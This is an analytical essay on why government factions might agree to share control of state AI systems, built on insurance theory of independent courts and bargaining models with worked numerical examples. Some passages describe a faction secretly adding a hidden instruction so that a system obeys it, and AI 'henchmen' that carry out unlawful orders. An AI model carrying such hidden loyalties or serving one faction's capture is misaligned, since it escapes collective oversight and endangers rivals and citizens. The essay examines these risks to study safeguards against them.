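# Uncertainty over future factional dominance as a reason elites accept shared control of state AI

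## Factions, state AI and what it means to share control

Governments use artificial intelligence in administration, policing, intelligence and war, and the people who decide whose orders these systems follow seldom agree. Suppose a government contains three groups: the circle around the head of government, a wing of the ruling party that hopes to supply the next leader, and the security service. The government is about to adopt an AI system that will sort intelligence, assign police patrols and fly the army's drones. None of the groups is confident that it will lead the government in five years. Each wants sole control of the system and would hate for another group to have it. They could fight for control, or they could agree that the system will act only on instructions from a council where all three sit and none has a majority. When would they choose the council?

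The question here is what incentives elites have to share control of state AI, whether or not they are public-spirited. A faction is a group within a ruling elite, such as a party wing, a security service or a leader's circle, that competes with other groups for control of the state. State AI means the AI systems that a government uses or commands for administration, policing, intelligence or war. Under shared control, state AI acts only on the authority of a collective body, meaning a council, court, legislature or similar institution in which no faction decides alone. Capture means that one faction gains sole command of state AI, openly or in secret.

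Shared control is a narrower idea than it may sound. If the three groups each buy their own system, they have divided state AI rather than shared it, which brings different dangers. If the council can only advise, or learns of an order after the drones have flown, then whoever gave the order has sole command in practice. The security service could also capture the system secretly if it picks the engineers who can alter it, because they could add a hidden instruction to obey the service while the council goes on meeting. Capture can also be open and legal, since a constitution that makes the head of government commander-in-chief might give one faction control of the drones. Even under shared control, two factions on a council of three can act together against the third.

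### What obedient AI replaces

Factions often fight over ministries, but losing one rarely destroys a faction. A finance minister commands a large budget but works through officials, who can delay, leak, resign or wait for the next minister. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) points out that even dictators rely on other people to stay in power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes two ways in which dependence on police, spies and soldiers restrains a government. If it treats these forces too badly, or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. They can also refuse particular orders, collectively or individually. Automating the security forces weakens both restraints, and a faction with sole control of the automated forces would need far less consent from anyone.

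Some of those refusals come from fear of punishment. An article in Lawfare discusses a hypothetical from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in the US Supreme Court case *Trump v. United States*, in which a president orders the Navy's Seal Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Members of the military would have a legal duty to refuse, whether or not the president was immune from prosecution. The article quotes the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, who called the threat of criminal sanction for subordinates "a very powerful check on executive branch officials". But nobody can meaningfully punish an AI agent. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues call government AI agents that are not designed to follow the law "AI henchmen", and warn that they may be much more willing than human employees to carry out unlawful orders. Whether a system refuses unlawful orders, and whose orders it follows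 when two conflict, are design choices, so factions have reason to quarrel over them before the system goes into service.

Competition between countries may speed up the replacement of human operators with AI, whatever the factions want. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military leaders who compare the two will conclude that AI systems should take over, since they are faster, potentially cheaper and free of human limitations. Failing to adopt them may come to look irresponsible.

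*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) holds that the power of autonomous AI neither comes from the state nor is authorised by law, and that officials cannot hold it to account. If this dissenting view is right, a faction that captured state AI might be in charge of it in name only, unable to steer it. That would be a good reason not to want sole command, but only for a faction that expected this outcome. A faction that expects the AI to obey will still compete for control of it.

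One can infer from these arguments that command of obedient AI is worth more to a faction than command of a ministry, and that losing it to a rival is worse. A faction that loses the finance ministry can hope to regain it at the next reshuffle, but a rival that controls state AI may be able to prevent the reshuffle. These higher stakes make protection against that loss more attractive, but they also make it more tempting to seize the system first.

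### Gambles, certain shares and promises

How much a faction would give up for protection depends partly on its attitude to risk. A risk-averse faction prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average result. Ginsburg (2002) gives a political example in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, which explains independent courts as insurance for politicians who may lose power. A risk-averse party would rather be certain of governing for one year than have a one-in-four chance of governing for four, even though both options average one year.

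Economists measure this preference with the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that someone values exactly as much as a given gamble. In the lecture notes *Choice under Uncertainty*, Levin (2006) derives it from a utility function, which assigns a value to each amount a person might receive. A person is risk-averse if each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, as it does when utility is the square root of the amount. Suppose a faction with this utility function has an even chance of ending up with 100 units or 25 units of something it cares about, such as posts, money or safety. The square roots are 10 and 5, so the gamble's average utility is 7.5. The certainty equivalent is 7.5 squared, or 56.25 units, while the gamble's average outcome is 62.5 units. The faction would therefore give up as much as 6.25 units on average to avoid the risk.

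That discount grows quickly as defeat gets worse. If the loser gets nothing instead of 25, the average payoff falls to 50 units but the certainty equivalent falls to 25, so the faction would accept half the average to avoid the gamble. A leader can also prefer the gamble. One whose utility rises with the square of the amount would value the original gamble at about 73 units and turn down a guaranteed 62.5. The arithmetic does not determine which attitude faction leaders have, and people who have fought their way to the top of a government may well be more willing to gamble than most.

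The factions in the example also know their odds, which real factions do not. In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson follows the economist Frank Knight in using "risk" only for choices where the chooser knows the probabilities, or can reasonably act as if she did, as at a roulette wheel. Betting on a football match is a choice under "uncertainty", because no one knows the chance that the star striker will get injured. Under "unawareness", the chooser cannot even list everything that might happen, and Stefánsson says people may suspect they are in this position with new technologies. Factions bargaining over state AI are somewhere between uncertainty and unawareness. They have to guess their chances, and their guesses may not agree. If two rivals each believe they are likely to win, a split that looks generous from outside will satisfy neither.

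Even when both sides want a deal, they may not be able to make one. Suppose two factions face the original gamble against each other, so that the winner gets 100 units and the loser 25. If they agree beforehand to split the total evenly, each gets a certain 62.5, which both prefer to a gamble worth 56.25. But once one faction has won, it can keep the deal and get 62.5 or break it and get 100, so it does better by breaking the deal unless it would lose more than 37.5 units by doing so. The other faction can foresee this, so it has no reason to rely on the promise. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself now.

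Parties to an ordinary contract can go to court if one of them breaks it. Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas observe that politics is different because the bargaining is among powerful players who can, by definition, go back on their agreements. Ginsburg finds the same temptation among people who draft constitutions. While they don't know what position they will hold, they all want the bargain to last, including those who would try to escape it after winning. The problem may be worse with state AI, since the disputed system could be part of the force a court would need to enforce its judgment.

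### Two kinds of uncertainty

In the opening case, nobody knows who will lead the government in five years. That could describe two quite different situations.

In one of them, the head of government's circle already commands the AI system and doesn't know how long it will keep that command. The idea of insurance applies to this uncertainty about keeping power. The circle would have to accept limits on its command today in return for protection when it loses power. A faction's premium is what it gives up in this way while in power. The other two factions give up nothing comparable at this stage, because they don't command the system.

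In the other situation, the AI system is still on order, the succession is open, and no faction has sole command yet. The factions are uncertain who will win a future contest, and if they bargain at this stage, each gives up only a chance of sole command. Philosophers and economists describe an extreme version of this uncertainty as a veil of ignorance, in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold under them. In the economist John Harsanyi's version, as Levin summarises it, a person imagines being equally likely to end up in any individual's position in society. Real factions are only partly behind such a veil. A security service, for example, knows that it is the security service and roughly how many armed people it has.

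The two situations also differ in timing. Uncertainty about keeping power can return with every election or party congress, so an incumbent that refuses limits this year might accept them after a bad result. Uncertainty about a decisive contest ends when somebody wins, and if the winner can then prevent further contests, the chance to bargain is lost. A government could pass from the second situation to the first on the day the system is switched on.

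Scholars do not always keep the two apart. In Ginsburg's model, politicians design a court before they face an election. That timing is much like early bargaining, yet he calls it insurance. He says he uses the word loosely and that his theory doesn't require risk aversion, because a party that cares only about its average outcome will still value a court's protection if it is more likely than not to be out of power. The distinction matters more for state AI than for his courts, because a faction already in command can use the system to stay in command.

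### Where the four views part

According to insurance theory, leaders who may lose power accept independent courts because those courts will protect them afterwards. If the theory extends to AI, they would accept shared control for the same reason. The early-bargaining view is that factions will agree to share control before a contest because they prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on everything. A third view, opposed to both, is that insecure leaders want obedient institutions, which help them stay in power. A fourth view is that sharing depends on force and lasts only while the other factions can punish a ruler who stops sharing.

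These views disagree about what insecure factions want. A head of government who fears defeat next year might want a council to restrain the successor, or a system to spy on the likely successor now. Showing that a leader is insecure therefore does not show which one the leader will choose.

They also differ on whether factions stay uncertain long enough to agree. Negotiations take time, and factions learn who is ahead as they negotiate. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect that as it becomes clearer who might gain massive power from AI, those people will do more to hold on to it, until it is no longer possible to agree on restrictions that nearly everyone would once have accepted.

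A deal to share control also raises the question of whether anyone can hold the eventual winner to it. For courts, Ginsburg answers that constitutions are hard to amend and courts are hard to manipulate. If sharing rests on force, those obstacles depend on who can enforce them, and so on whether the losing factions can still call on soldiers, officials or crowds once machines do much of the work.

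Most of the evidence on these three points comes from studies of courts and dictatorships, and the argument about AI largely extends their findings. Writers who deal with AI directly, such as Kulveit and colleagues or MacAskill and Moorhouse, reason about what advanced systems would make possible, without a record of factions bargaining over such systems. State AI also differs from courts in ways that affect the outcome. A court needs officials to carry out a ruling against the government, whereas state AI could carry out its instructions itself. Rivals can also see some of a court's independence each time the government loses a case, but they may see no sign that a faction has secretly captured an AI system until it uses the system against them.

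## Leaders who may lose power accept limits as insurance

In an early economic explanation of independent courts, William Landes and Richard Posner argued in 1975 that legislators benefit from such courts while still in office, whether or not they expect to lose power. In their account, legislators trade laws for the support of interest groups, and a group will offer little for a law that the next legislature can twist to other ends. Judges who owe nothing to the current legislature will keep applying the law as its makers intended, so the deal lasts longer and legislators can ask for more support in return.

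Ginsburg objects that the next legislature can break such a deal without the judges' help, because it can repeal the law and it sets the judges' salaries and budget. In 1994, Mark Ramseyer offered an explanation based on elections instead. In his theory, politicians in power prefer judges they can manipulate, and want independent ones only when they expect elections to continue and expect to lose them.

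Japan was his main example of the opposite case. The Liberal Democratic Party governed continuously from 1955 to 1993. It could count on elections continuing and on winning them, so it had little to gain from judges who might rule against it. Ginsburg cites some evidence that Japan's Supreme Court was more conservative than the appeals courts below it and served the party as a political instrument. Japan held regular elections throughout, which suggests that elections alone don't give rulers a reason to make judges independent.

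Ginsburg moved the argument from ordinary laws to constitutions and called it insurance. His version and Landes and Posner's lead to opposite predictions about dominant parties. If courts exist to make promises believable, as Landes and Posner argue, demand for them should be greatest where one party is much stronger than the rest, because the small parties will fear it most. If courts are insurance, a dominant party will want the weakest court it can get, because it expects to be the one restrained.

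French history fits the insurance explanation. Charles de Gaulle, who was confident of his own popularity, built the 1958 constitution around a strong executive. Its Constitutional Council could review laws only before they took effect, and only at the request of a few office-holders. This checked parliament without exposing the government to lawsuits from citizens. In 1974 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing gave minority groups in parliament the right to bring cases too. His small party governed in a coalition and could expect to be such a minority before long.

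### Seoul, Taipei, Ulaanbaatar and Mexico City

Ginsburg's 2003 book *Judicial Review in New Democracies* compares the constitutional courts of Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia. South Korea rewrote its constitution in 1987, when the military-backed ruling party and two rival opposition leaders all had a realistic chance of winning the presidency. The new constitution created a court that ordinary citizens can petition directly. In Taiwan, the Kuomintang had governed for four decades and managed the transition to democracy itself. The constitutional court there gained real power slowly, as the party's hold loosened. Mongolia's former communists still dominated the assembly that adopted the 1992 constitution, under which parliament can reject the court's initial ruling and force the full bench to decide again. South Korea's court, the most accessible of the three, emerged where politicians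 were least sure of winning. However, Ginsburg is the theory's main proponent and selected the cases himself, so they are better as illustrations of the theory than as tests of it.

*Judicial Reform as Insurance Policy* (Finkel 2005) applies the theory to Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which by 1994 had been in power for 65 years. The party still held the presidency and both chambers of Congress but had begun to lose state and local contests. That December the new president, Ernesto Zedillo, gave the Supreme Court much wider powers to strike down laws, including at the request of a third of either chamber. These protections were in place before the PRI lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000.

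The PRI also limited how much power it gave up. Striking down a law took the votes of eight of the eleven justices, and the reform removed everyone then on the court, so Zedillo could nominate the candidates to replace them. This fits Ginsburg's point that politicians have more reason to accept judicial review the more loyal they expect the judges to be. It also makes the motive unclear, because a president who fills a court with his own nominees may be protecting his party against defeat or just strengthening his current position.

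Of these cases, Mexico most closely resembles a faction that already controls state AI and is unsure how long it will keep that control, whereas the South Korean parties bargained before anyone had won.

### Why the winner might go on obeying

Insurance explains why a party worried about losing power would create a court, but not why the next government would obey it. Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, proposes that two parties that expect to keep competing use the court to hold each other to restraint. In his formal model, this arrangement can last if politics is competitive enough, judicial doctrine is moderate enough, and the parties are sufficiently averse to risk and concerned about the future. Stephenson reports that a preliminary empirical test supported the model's main hypotheses.

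An invented example, much simpler than his model, shows the effect of these conditions. Two parties fight an election every term. Without a court, the winner gets 100 units and the loser gets nothing. A court that both parties obey moves 30 units from the winner to the loser, leaving them with 70 and 30. If each party wins half the time, it averages 50 units per term with or without the court, so a party that cares only about its average has no reason to want one. If the parties are instead risk-averse, with the same square-root utility as the faction in the earlier example, the contest without a court is worth the same to them as a guaranteed 25 units per term. The contest with a court is worth about 48.

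The party in office must still resist taking 100 units this term instead of 70. If one breach ends the arrangement for good, obeying the court is worthwhile only for a party that gives next term at least 46 per cent of the weight it gives this one. A stricter court, which left the winner 55 units and the loser 45, would raise that figure to about 56 per cent, because the winner would gain 45 units from a breach instead of 30. A party that expects to win more than about 77 per cent of the time would rather have no court, however patient it is.

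The example also shows why Stephenson's argument has to assume risk aversion while Ginsburg's does not. Ginsburg's argument relies on a party expecting to be out of power more often than not, and two competing parties cannot both be right to expect that. Risk aversion gives both parties a reason to keep the court, whichever one is in office.

Factions that share control of state AI would be tempted to break the limits on its use every time they led the government. To keep to the limits, they would also need to believe that there will be a next term. A faction that could use AI to make its victory permanent would have no later terms to weigh against what it would gain by breaking them.

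### What the insurance covers

*The Forms and Limits of Constitutions as Political Insurance* (Dixon and Ginsburg, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of insurance for politicians who may lose office: power, policy and personal. Power insurance helps them compete for office again, for example when a court stops the new government from tilting the electoral rules. Policy insurance protects the policies they enacted. Personal insurance protects them from retaliation, such as a politically motivated prosecution. Personal insurance may be the most basic, since a former leader in prison gains little from the survival of their policies.

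There is some evidence that independent courts protect leaders who lose power. Epperly (2013), in *The Provision of Insurance?*, looked at what happened to leaders after they left office between 1960 and 2004, and found that those in countries with more independent courts were significantly more likely to escape punishment. Part of the reason may be that obedient judges don't stay loyal to the people who appointed them. Gretchen Helmke's research on Argentina describes "strategic defection", in which judges who fear for their jobs turn against a government that is about to fall and side with its likely successor.

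An AI system that obeys whoever holds an office would begin serving a new leader sooner than any judge would. The head of government's circle might benefit from the system until it lost office, and then become the system's first target. This gives the circle a strong reason to accept shared control, though the argument is inferred from courts and nobody has tested it on AI. The argument fails if the circle can secretly build a lasting loyalty to itself into the system before leaving. It would then have protection that a departing ruler can't get from judges, and would not need shared control.

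The three kinds of insurance suggest different rules for state AI. Power insurance would require the council to forbid using the system to spy on rival candidates. Policy insurance would stop a new government from rewriting overnight the instructions the system follows when it pays benefits or issues permits. A faction worried about personal safety would want the council's consent to be required before the system tracked a former minister or compiled a criminal case against one, and it might care very little about permits.

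### When a faction would accept limits

In Ginsburg's inequality, drafters adopt judicial review if the chance of electoral defeat, multiplied by the loss they expect from it, exceeds the losses the court will impose on them. The rule below is an illustration that adapts this inequality to state AI, using invented numbers.

Let q be the chance that a faction in command loses control, and L its loss if an unbound rival takes over. Let e be the fraction of L that the limits would prevent, and c the premium, which the faction pays only while it stays in power. Without limits, the faction's expected loss is qL. With limits, it is q(1 − e)L if the faction loses control plus (1 − q)c if it doesn't. Accepting is therefore better when

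q·e·L > (1 − q)·c

or, rearranged, when

q > c / (c + e·L).

If L is 100, e is 0.5 and c is 20, the threshold is 20/70, or about 29 per cent. A faction should accept the limits only if its chance of losing control is higher than that.

That result assumes a faction that cares only about averages. Suppose it starts with 100 units and could lose them all. With the square-root utility used above, it would accept limits once its chance of losing control passed about 13 per cent. If it liked gambling, with utility rising as the square of the amount, it would refuse limits until that chance reached about 59 per cent. Impatience also matters. A leader who is neutral about risk but gives losses after leaving office half the weight of today's premium has a threshold of about 44 per cent. Two leaders with identical prospects could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to accept limits.

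L also depends on which rival takes over, so a small chance of a terrible successor can give leaders more reason to share control than a larger chance of a tolerable one. In the opening case, the head of government's circle might expect to lose 30 units if the party wing came to power and 300 if the security service did. If the circle gives the party wing a 20 per cent chance of taking over and the security service 10 per cent, and e is 0.5, limits would save it 18 units on average. That is more than the expected premium of 14, so it should accept. If the party wing had the whole 30 per cent chance, limits would save the circle only 4.5 units and it should refuse.

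### How AI could change each term

No one has measured any of these quantities for state AI, so the directions suggested here are inferences from how courts work and from the earlier argument that obedient machines could replace officials and soldiers who might refuse an order.

State AI probably raises L, the loss under an unbound rival, because a new government that commands AI for policing and intelligence needs fewer willing helpers to find and punish its predecessors. With the other numbers as before, doubling L to 200 lowers the threshold from 0.29 to about 0.17, and raising it to 400 lowers it to 0.09. If insurance theory carries over, this power to punish predecessors is both the most alarming feature of state AI and the main reason to share control of it. How much L rises depends on what the system does, and losing control of software that schedules road repairs would add little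 to it.

But high stakes help only if the limits work, and AI could easily reduce e, the protection they give. If L quadruples to 400 while e falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.5, so the factions have less reason to agree even though they have more to fear. Court design offers some guidance on how to keep e high. Ginsburg notes that if a president can appoint all the judges, the court no longer offers much insurance. The equivalent for state AI would be a council whose engineers all answer to one faction. Some countries, including Italy and South Korea, let three institutions each choose a third of the judges. Ginsburg warns that such appointees may act purely as agents of whoever chose them, which can leave the court fragmented or deadlocked. A deadlocked court leaves a disputed law in place, but if a council deadlocks over a drone, someone must have decided beforehand whether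 it flies or stays on the ground.

He also expects politicians who foresee defeat to want wide access to the court, because they will need to bring cases themselves. Similarly, the limits a faction accepted on state AI while in power would protect it once it was out of government only if it could see the record of what the system had been told to do and demand a hearing.

AI could also raise e higher than any court can. A system that will not act without the consent of several factions, or that refuses unlawful orders as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, would protect the losing side without waiting for officials to enforce a judgment. This protection depends on engineering that the losing side can trust before it loses power.

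The premium, c, could be higher or lower for a council than for judicial review. Ginsburg calls judicial review cheap, since a few judges cost less than a second legislative chamber. Judges also review a small share of what a government does, usually afterwards. A council that must approve orders before the system acts takes far more of a ruler's time and restricts the ruler far more, and the more the system could have done, the more the ruler loses with each refusal. But the factions could confine the council to a few uses, such as surveillance of officials and armed force inside the country, and exempt the tax office. If that cut c from 20 to 5 and e only from 0.5 to 0.4, the threshold would fall to 0.11. Governments also sometimes welcome a court ruling against them because it lets them avoid blame for an unpopular policy, and a ruler might welcome a council for the same reason.

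A harder problem is that the chance of losing control, q, may depend on whether the faction accepts limits. With the original numbers, a faction with a 40 per cent chance of losing control under shared control has an expected loss of 32 units, of which 20 come from defeat and 12 from the premium. If its chance of losing control were still 40 per cent without limits, its expected loss would be 40 units and it should accept them. But a faction without limits might be able to use state AI to watch its rivals and spot plots early. If this lowers its chance of losing control by more than eight percentage points, to below 32 per cent, it does better to refuse.

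Compliant courts can also help a ruler stay in office, so this difficulty is not unique to AI, though state AI may help much more. But it might instead make every ruler less safe, if a rival faction or a few engineers could take over a government's forces without persuading many soldiers to join them. An incumbent who feared such a takeover would have more reason to accept a council, provided the council made the system harder to seize.

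### Tests in democracies

Ginsburg tested whether leaders respond to these incentives in 18 post-communist countries, all but one of them in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. He measured party strength as the gap in seats between the two largest parties or blocs. He predicted that a wide gap would make the leading party confident, and so lead to a smaller court, shorter terms for judges and narrower public access. All three relationships were in the predicted direction, but only the one with court size was statistically significant. Courts had about one fewer judge for every ten percentage points in the seat gap. (The paper prints the coefficient as −.10, but its own data give roughly −10.) The gap was also significantly related to an index combining the three features.

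This is suggestive evidence from a small sample. In Ginsburg's data, party strength accounts for about a quarter of the variation in court size, which is an odd measure of independence. He reasons that a larger bench deliberates more accurately, but a president who wants to pack a court might also like a larger bench. Ginsburg treated life appointments as eleven-year terms, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary. In most cases he took party strength from the first election after the constitution came into force, because one-party rule had left no earlier results worth using. By then the drafters' uncertainty was over, and the constitution itself may have influenced the result.

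A court's original design may not last, as Belarus shows. The country has the smallest seat gap in the sample, 0.03, and its 1994 constitution gave judges eleven-year terms. Two years later, President Alexander Lukashenko used a referendum to rewrite the constitution and took the power to appoint half the court.

A much larger study covers 85 democracies from 1960 to 2006, with more than 2,200 country-years (one country observed in one year). According to the study, earlier research had tested only half of the theory. People insure against events that are both reasonably likely and harmful, but researchers had usually measured only the likelihood of losing office (q above), through electoral competition, and not how harmful the loss would be (L).

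To capture both, the researchers multiplied two numbers. The first is an index of political competition that runs from 0, where the opposition holds no seats in the legislature, to 1, where a single opposition party holds them all. The second is one plus the share of the country's post-war leaders who suffered prison, exile or death after leaving office. If two countries both score 0.4 on competition, but one has punished every former leader and the other none, their demand for insurance is 0.8 and 0.4 respectively. By 1970, more than 60 per cent of Venezuela's post-war leaders had been punished, compared with 12.5 per cent in Costa Rica and none in India.

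The study measures how independent judges are in practice with a score that combines eight existing measures. It compares each country with itself over time, so lasting national differences in law or culture can't produce the result, and it controls for income and the age of the democracy. Courts were more independent when demand for insurance was higher. A rise in demand from the first quartile (0.37) to the third (0.57) corresponds to one standard deviation more independence, about as large as the change in Botswana's courts between the late 1970s and the mid-2000s. The combined measure of demand also fitted the data better than competition alone, which is some evidence that leaders consider how bad defeat would be as well as how likely it is.

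The direction of cause is less certain. A country with weak courts may punish more of its former leaders, so past judicial independence could affect the supposed cause. To address this, the researchers used instruments, which are variables that should affect the courts only by changing the demand for insurance. Oil money helps incumbents win elections, and leaders notice what happens to their counterparts in neighbouring states. The main instrument multiplies the value of a country's oil production by one plus the share of former leaders punished in those states. A second instrument replaces oil with foreign aid. The one-standard-deviation figure comes from the model that uses both instruments.

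Neither instrument is clearly valid. Donors often pay for court reform, so aid could affect judges directly. A government that relies on oil revenue may feel less need to reassure investors with reliable courts. A regional wave of repression could change both how neighbouring countries treat former leaders and how independent judges are at home. A test of whether the two instruments give compatible answers fell just short of the usual threshold for concluding that they don't (p = 0.08). Because both include the neighbours' record, they could also agree on a wrong answer.

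Gridlock, rather than insurance, may explain the link between political competition and independent courts. Boston argues in *Political competition and judicial independence* that a legislature divided among many parties has trouble enacting anything, regardless of how likely the government is to lose office. Courts then have more room to step in. The competition index in the 85-country study measures how much of the legislature the opposition controls, so it would pick up this effect too. For state AI, insurance theory implies that a leader worried about losing power will offer to share control. If gridlock explains the pattern, a council might gain authority that no leader wanted it to have, because the factions can't agree on how to take it away.

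The study leaves out the premium for lack of a good way to measure it. It does suggest that the usual prediction might reverse where each side regards the other as an existential threat and the court as already partisan. Other research has found that competition weakened courts in some countries. Factions fighting over state AI could well see each other as existential threats.

### A test in autocracies

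Most factional struggles over state AI like the opening case would take place where elections matter less or not at all. *The “Case” for Independent Courts* (Davis, 2024) tests insurance theory in autocracies from 1960 to 2010. Autocrats have more to insure against, since they usually lose power through coups or uprisings and may face prison, exile or execution afterwards. Davis gives the example of President Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan, who gave up his veto over the country's Constitutional Council in 2017 and resigned two years later.

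Nobody can observe how threatened a dictator feels, so Davis estimates it with a statistical model that predicts the risk of regime breakdown from the leader's age, the level of civil unrest and whether the country is in economic crisis. A second model uses this predicted risk as the measure of perceived threat and tests whether it is associated with judicial independence, scored from 0 to 1. Across 2,212 observations, a one-unit increase in predicted risk was associated with a 0.015 increase in independence. The association is statistically significant after controlling for the age of the court, income, regime type and the leader's time in office.

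An effect of 0.015 is small next to others in the same model, such as the 0.039 by which single-party regimes exceed the comparison group on independence. The larger worry is the first step, where R², a rough measure of how much of the outcome a model explains, is 0.006. Davis replies, fairly, that R² is a poor guide for this type of model and that the predictors are jointly significant. But with 2,528 observations, predictors can be jointly significant and still predict poorly, and one of the three, economic crisis, wasn't significant. Age is also an imperfect sign of political danger, because an old dictator may expect to die in office and so have no trial to fear, although his family and allies still might.

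Davis also does not report comparing each country with itself over time, which the 85-country study does. The result may therefore reflect lasting differences between countries that happen to have more unrest or older leaders and countries that don't.

Courts were more independent under single-party rule and less so under personalist rule, where nobody around the leader can restrain him. Independence also rose slightly with each year that a leader had been in office. The single-party result is surprising on a simple reading of insurance theory, because these regimes tend to last longer than other autocracies, so their leaders should feel safest and want the least protection. One possible explanation is that a ruling party has an organisation that outlives any one leader and members who expect to take turns at the top, whereas a personalist ruler has only subordinates. Party members would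 therefore have a use for a body that protects whoever is out of favour.

That explanation is speculative, but it points to something the threat measure can't detect. The first step predicts regime breakdown, meaning a fundamental change in the rules for choosing leaders. If a party wing pushes out the leader and the party keeps governing under the same rules, the regime has not broken down. Yet this may be the most likely way for a faction inside a ruling elite to lose control of state AI.

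## Before a winner is known, a certain share can beat a gamble

Insurance theory is about a faction that already has power and fears losing it. While the AI system is still on order, however, each faction has only a chance of winning command of it. The best-known arguments that factions would trade that chance for a guaranteed share come from philosophy and economics, and most of them are not about AI.

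### Choosing rules without knowing one's place

The philosopher John Rawls made the veil of ignorance famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he used it to rule out principles of justice that people had tailored to their own advantage. He argued that people behind the veil would judge each arrangement by how it treated whoever ended up worst off, a rule economists call maximin because it maximises the minimum. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes one of Rawls's principles as allowing social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged most.

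Harsanyi had used the same device in 1955 and reached a different conclusion, that people would choose the arrangement with the highest average utility.

Rawls's rule and Harsanyi's can favor different arrangements, as an invented example shows. Three factions must choose between two arrangements for state AI before they know which place each will occupy. Under sole command, the faction on top gets 90 units and the others get 15 each. Under a council, each faction gets 30, and slow decisions waste another 30. By Rawls's rule, the factions choose the council, because its worst place is worth 30 units instead of 15. By Harsanyi's, their choice depends on their attitudes to risk. With the square-root utility used earlier, an equal chance of each place under sole command is worth a guaranteed 33 units to them, so they would reject the council. With logarithmic utility, they are more risk-averse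 and the same lottery is worth 27, so they would accept it.

Harsanyi's version seems to describe factions better, since few politicians would give up a large gain just to improve the worst case slightly. It also allows that factions behind a veil might choose sole command.

In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) asked what rules self-interested people would choose for making collective decisions. This is closer to the factions' problem than Rawls and Harsanyi's question of what would be just. Someone drafting a constitution can't tell whether she will be on the winning or losing side of each later vote, so she has a selfish reason to choose rules that work well for a person who sometimes wins and sometimes loses.

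In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock describe two costs that a person choosing a decision rule has to balance. One is the harm she suffers from decisions that go against her, which falls as more people have to agree and disappears only if everyone must. The other is the cost of reaching agreement, which becomes very high near unanimity because people put so much effort into strategic bargaining. The best rule minimises the sum of the two, and they find nothing special about a simple majority. People would want something close to unanimity for decisions that could badly damage them, such as changes to property rights, but would accept a less demanding rule for ordinary public services.

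If this reasoning applies to state AI, the factions in the opening example might require all three votes before the system could compile a criminal case against a minister, but only two to change police patrols.

Buchanan and Tullock also say their argument fails once a dominant group is in power, because on purely economic grounds its members "would never rationally choose" rules that gave everyone else an equal part in government. They thought this mattered less where people can move between groups, because coalitions then tend not to last. But a faction that had captured state AI might well last, so their argument gives the other factions reason to hope for shared control only before the capture.

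The political scientist Adam Przeworski applied similar reasoning to countries emerging from dictatorship. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), he argued that parties who know little about their future strength will agree on checks and balances, which protect whoever turns out to be weak. When everyone knows who is stronger, the new institutions tend to ratify that advantage. Ginsburg's contrast between South Korea and Mongolia fits this argument as well as it fits insurance theory. In South Korea, three parties could each have won the presidency, while in Mongolia the former communists dominated the drafting.

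### The argument applied to AI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for early bargains over AI. Its main example is a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Before either wins, each could promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins. Both might agree, because they would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of them.

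The paper then extends the idea to power within one country. It suggests that virtually everyone in the United States might currently agree that no single person or tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. Such an agreement would protect the whole society from a dictator, but factions bargaining among themselves only have to protect themselves from one another. They could do so by agreeing to rule everyone else together.

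Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a numerical example of such a bargain. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) In the example, without a deal, either the United States or China will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly all future resources. The winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. Both have logarithmic utility, so each tenfold increase is worth the same to them, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

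Let p be the chance that the United States wins. Using logarithms to base 10, the winner's utility is 4 and the loser's is 0, so the average utility of the gamble is 4p for the United States and 4(1 − p) for China. The certainty equivalents are therefore 10^(4p) and 10^(4(1 − p)) units. The surplus is what is left of the total after each side has received its certainty equivalent, and a deal is possible only if it is not negative:

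surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

At even odds, each side values the gamble at only 100 units, although its average outcome is about 5,000. Any deal that gives each side more than 100 units is better for both than racing. The surplus from a deal is 9,800 units, or 98 per cent of the total, and an even split would give each side fifty times the value it places on the gamble.

The surplus shrinks as the odds become more uneven. It is 60.2 per cent of the total if one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, 36.9 per cent at 95 and 8.8 per cent at 99. At 99, the stronger side would demand at least 91 per cent of the total. Both sides prefer an even split to the gamble if each has between about an 8 and a 92 per cent chance of winning.

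The finding that a country with a 90 per cent chance of getting everything would settle for half depends heavily on the choice of utility function. With square-root utility, the surplus at 90 per cent would be about 18 per cent of the total, not 60, and an even split would suit both sides only when each side's odds of winning were between about 30 and 70 per cent.

The surplus also depends on how bad defeat is. If the loser kept 1,000 units and the winner got 9,000, two sides with logarithmic utility and even odds would each value the gamble at 3,000 units instead of 100. The surplus would then fall from 98 to 40 per cent. This matches the earlier finding that a faction has less reason to insure itself against a tolerable successor.

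Small guarantees can therefore be very valuable. Suppose that, instead of splitting the total, the two sides agree only that the winner will leave the loser 100 units. The winner gives up 1 per cent of the prize, but the value of the contest to each side rises from 100 units to about 995. For factions, the equivalent might be an agreement that whoever controls state AI won't use it to hunt down the losers. This is close to what Dixon and Ginsburg call personal insurance, and factions might find it much easier to accept than equal control.

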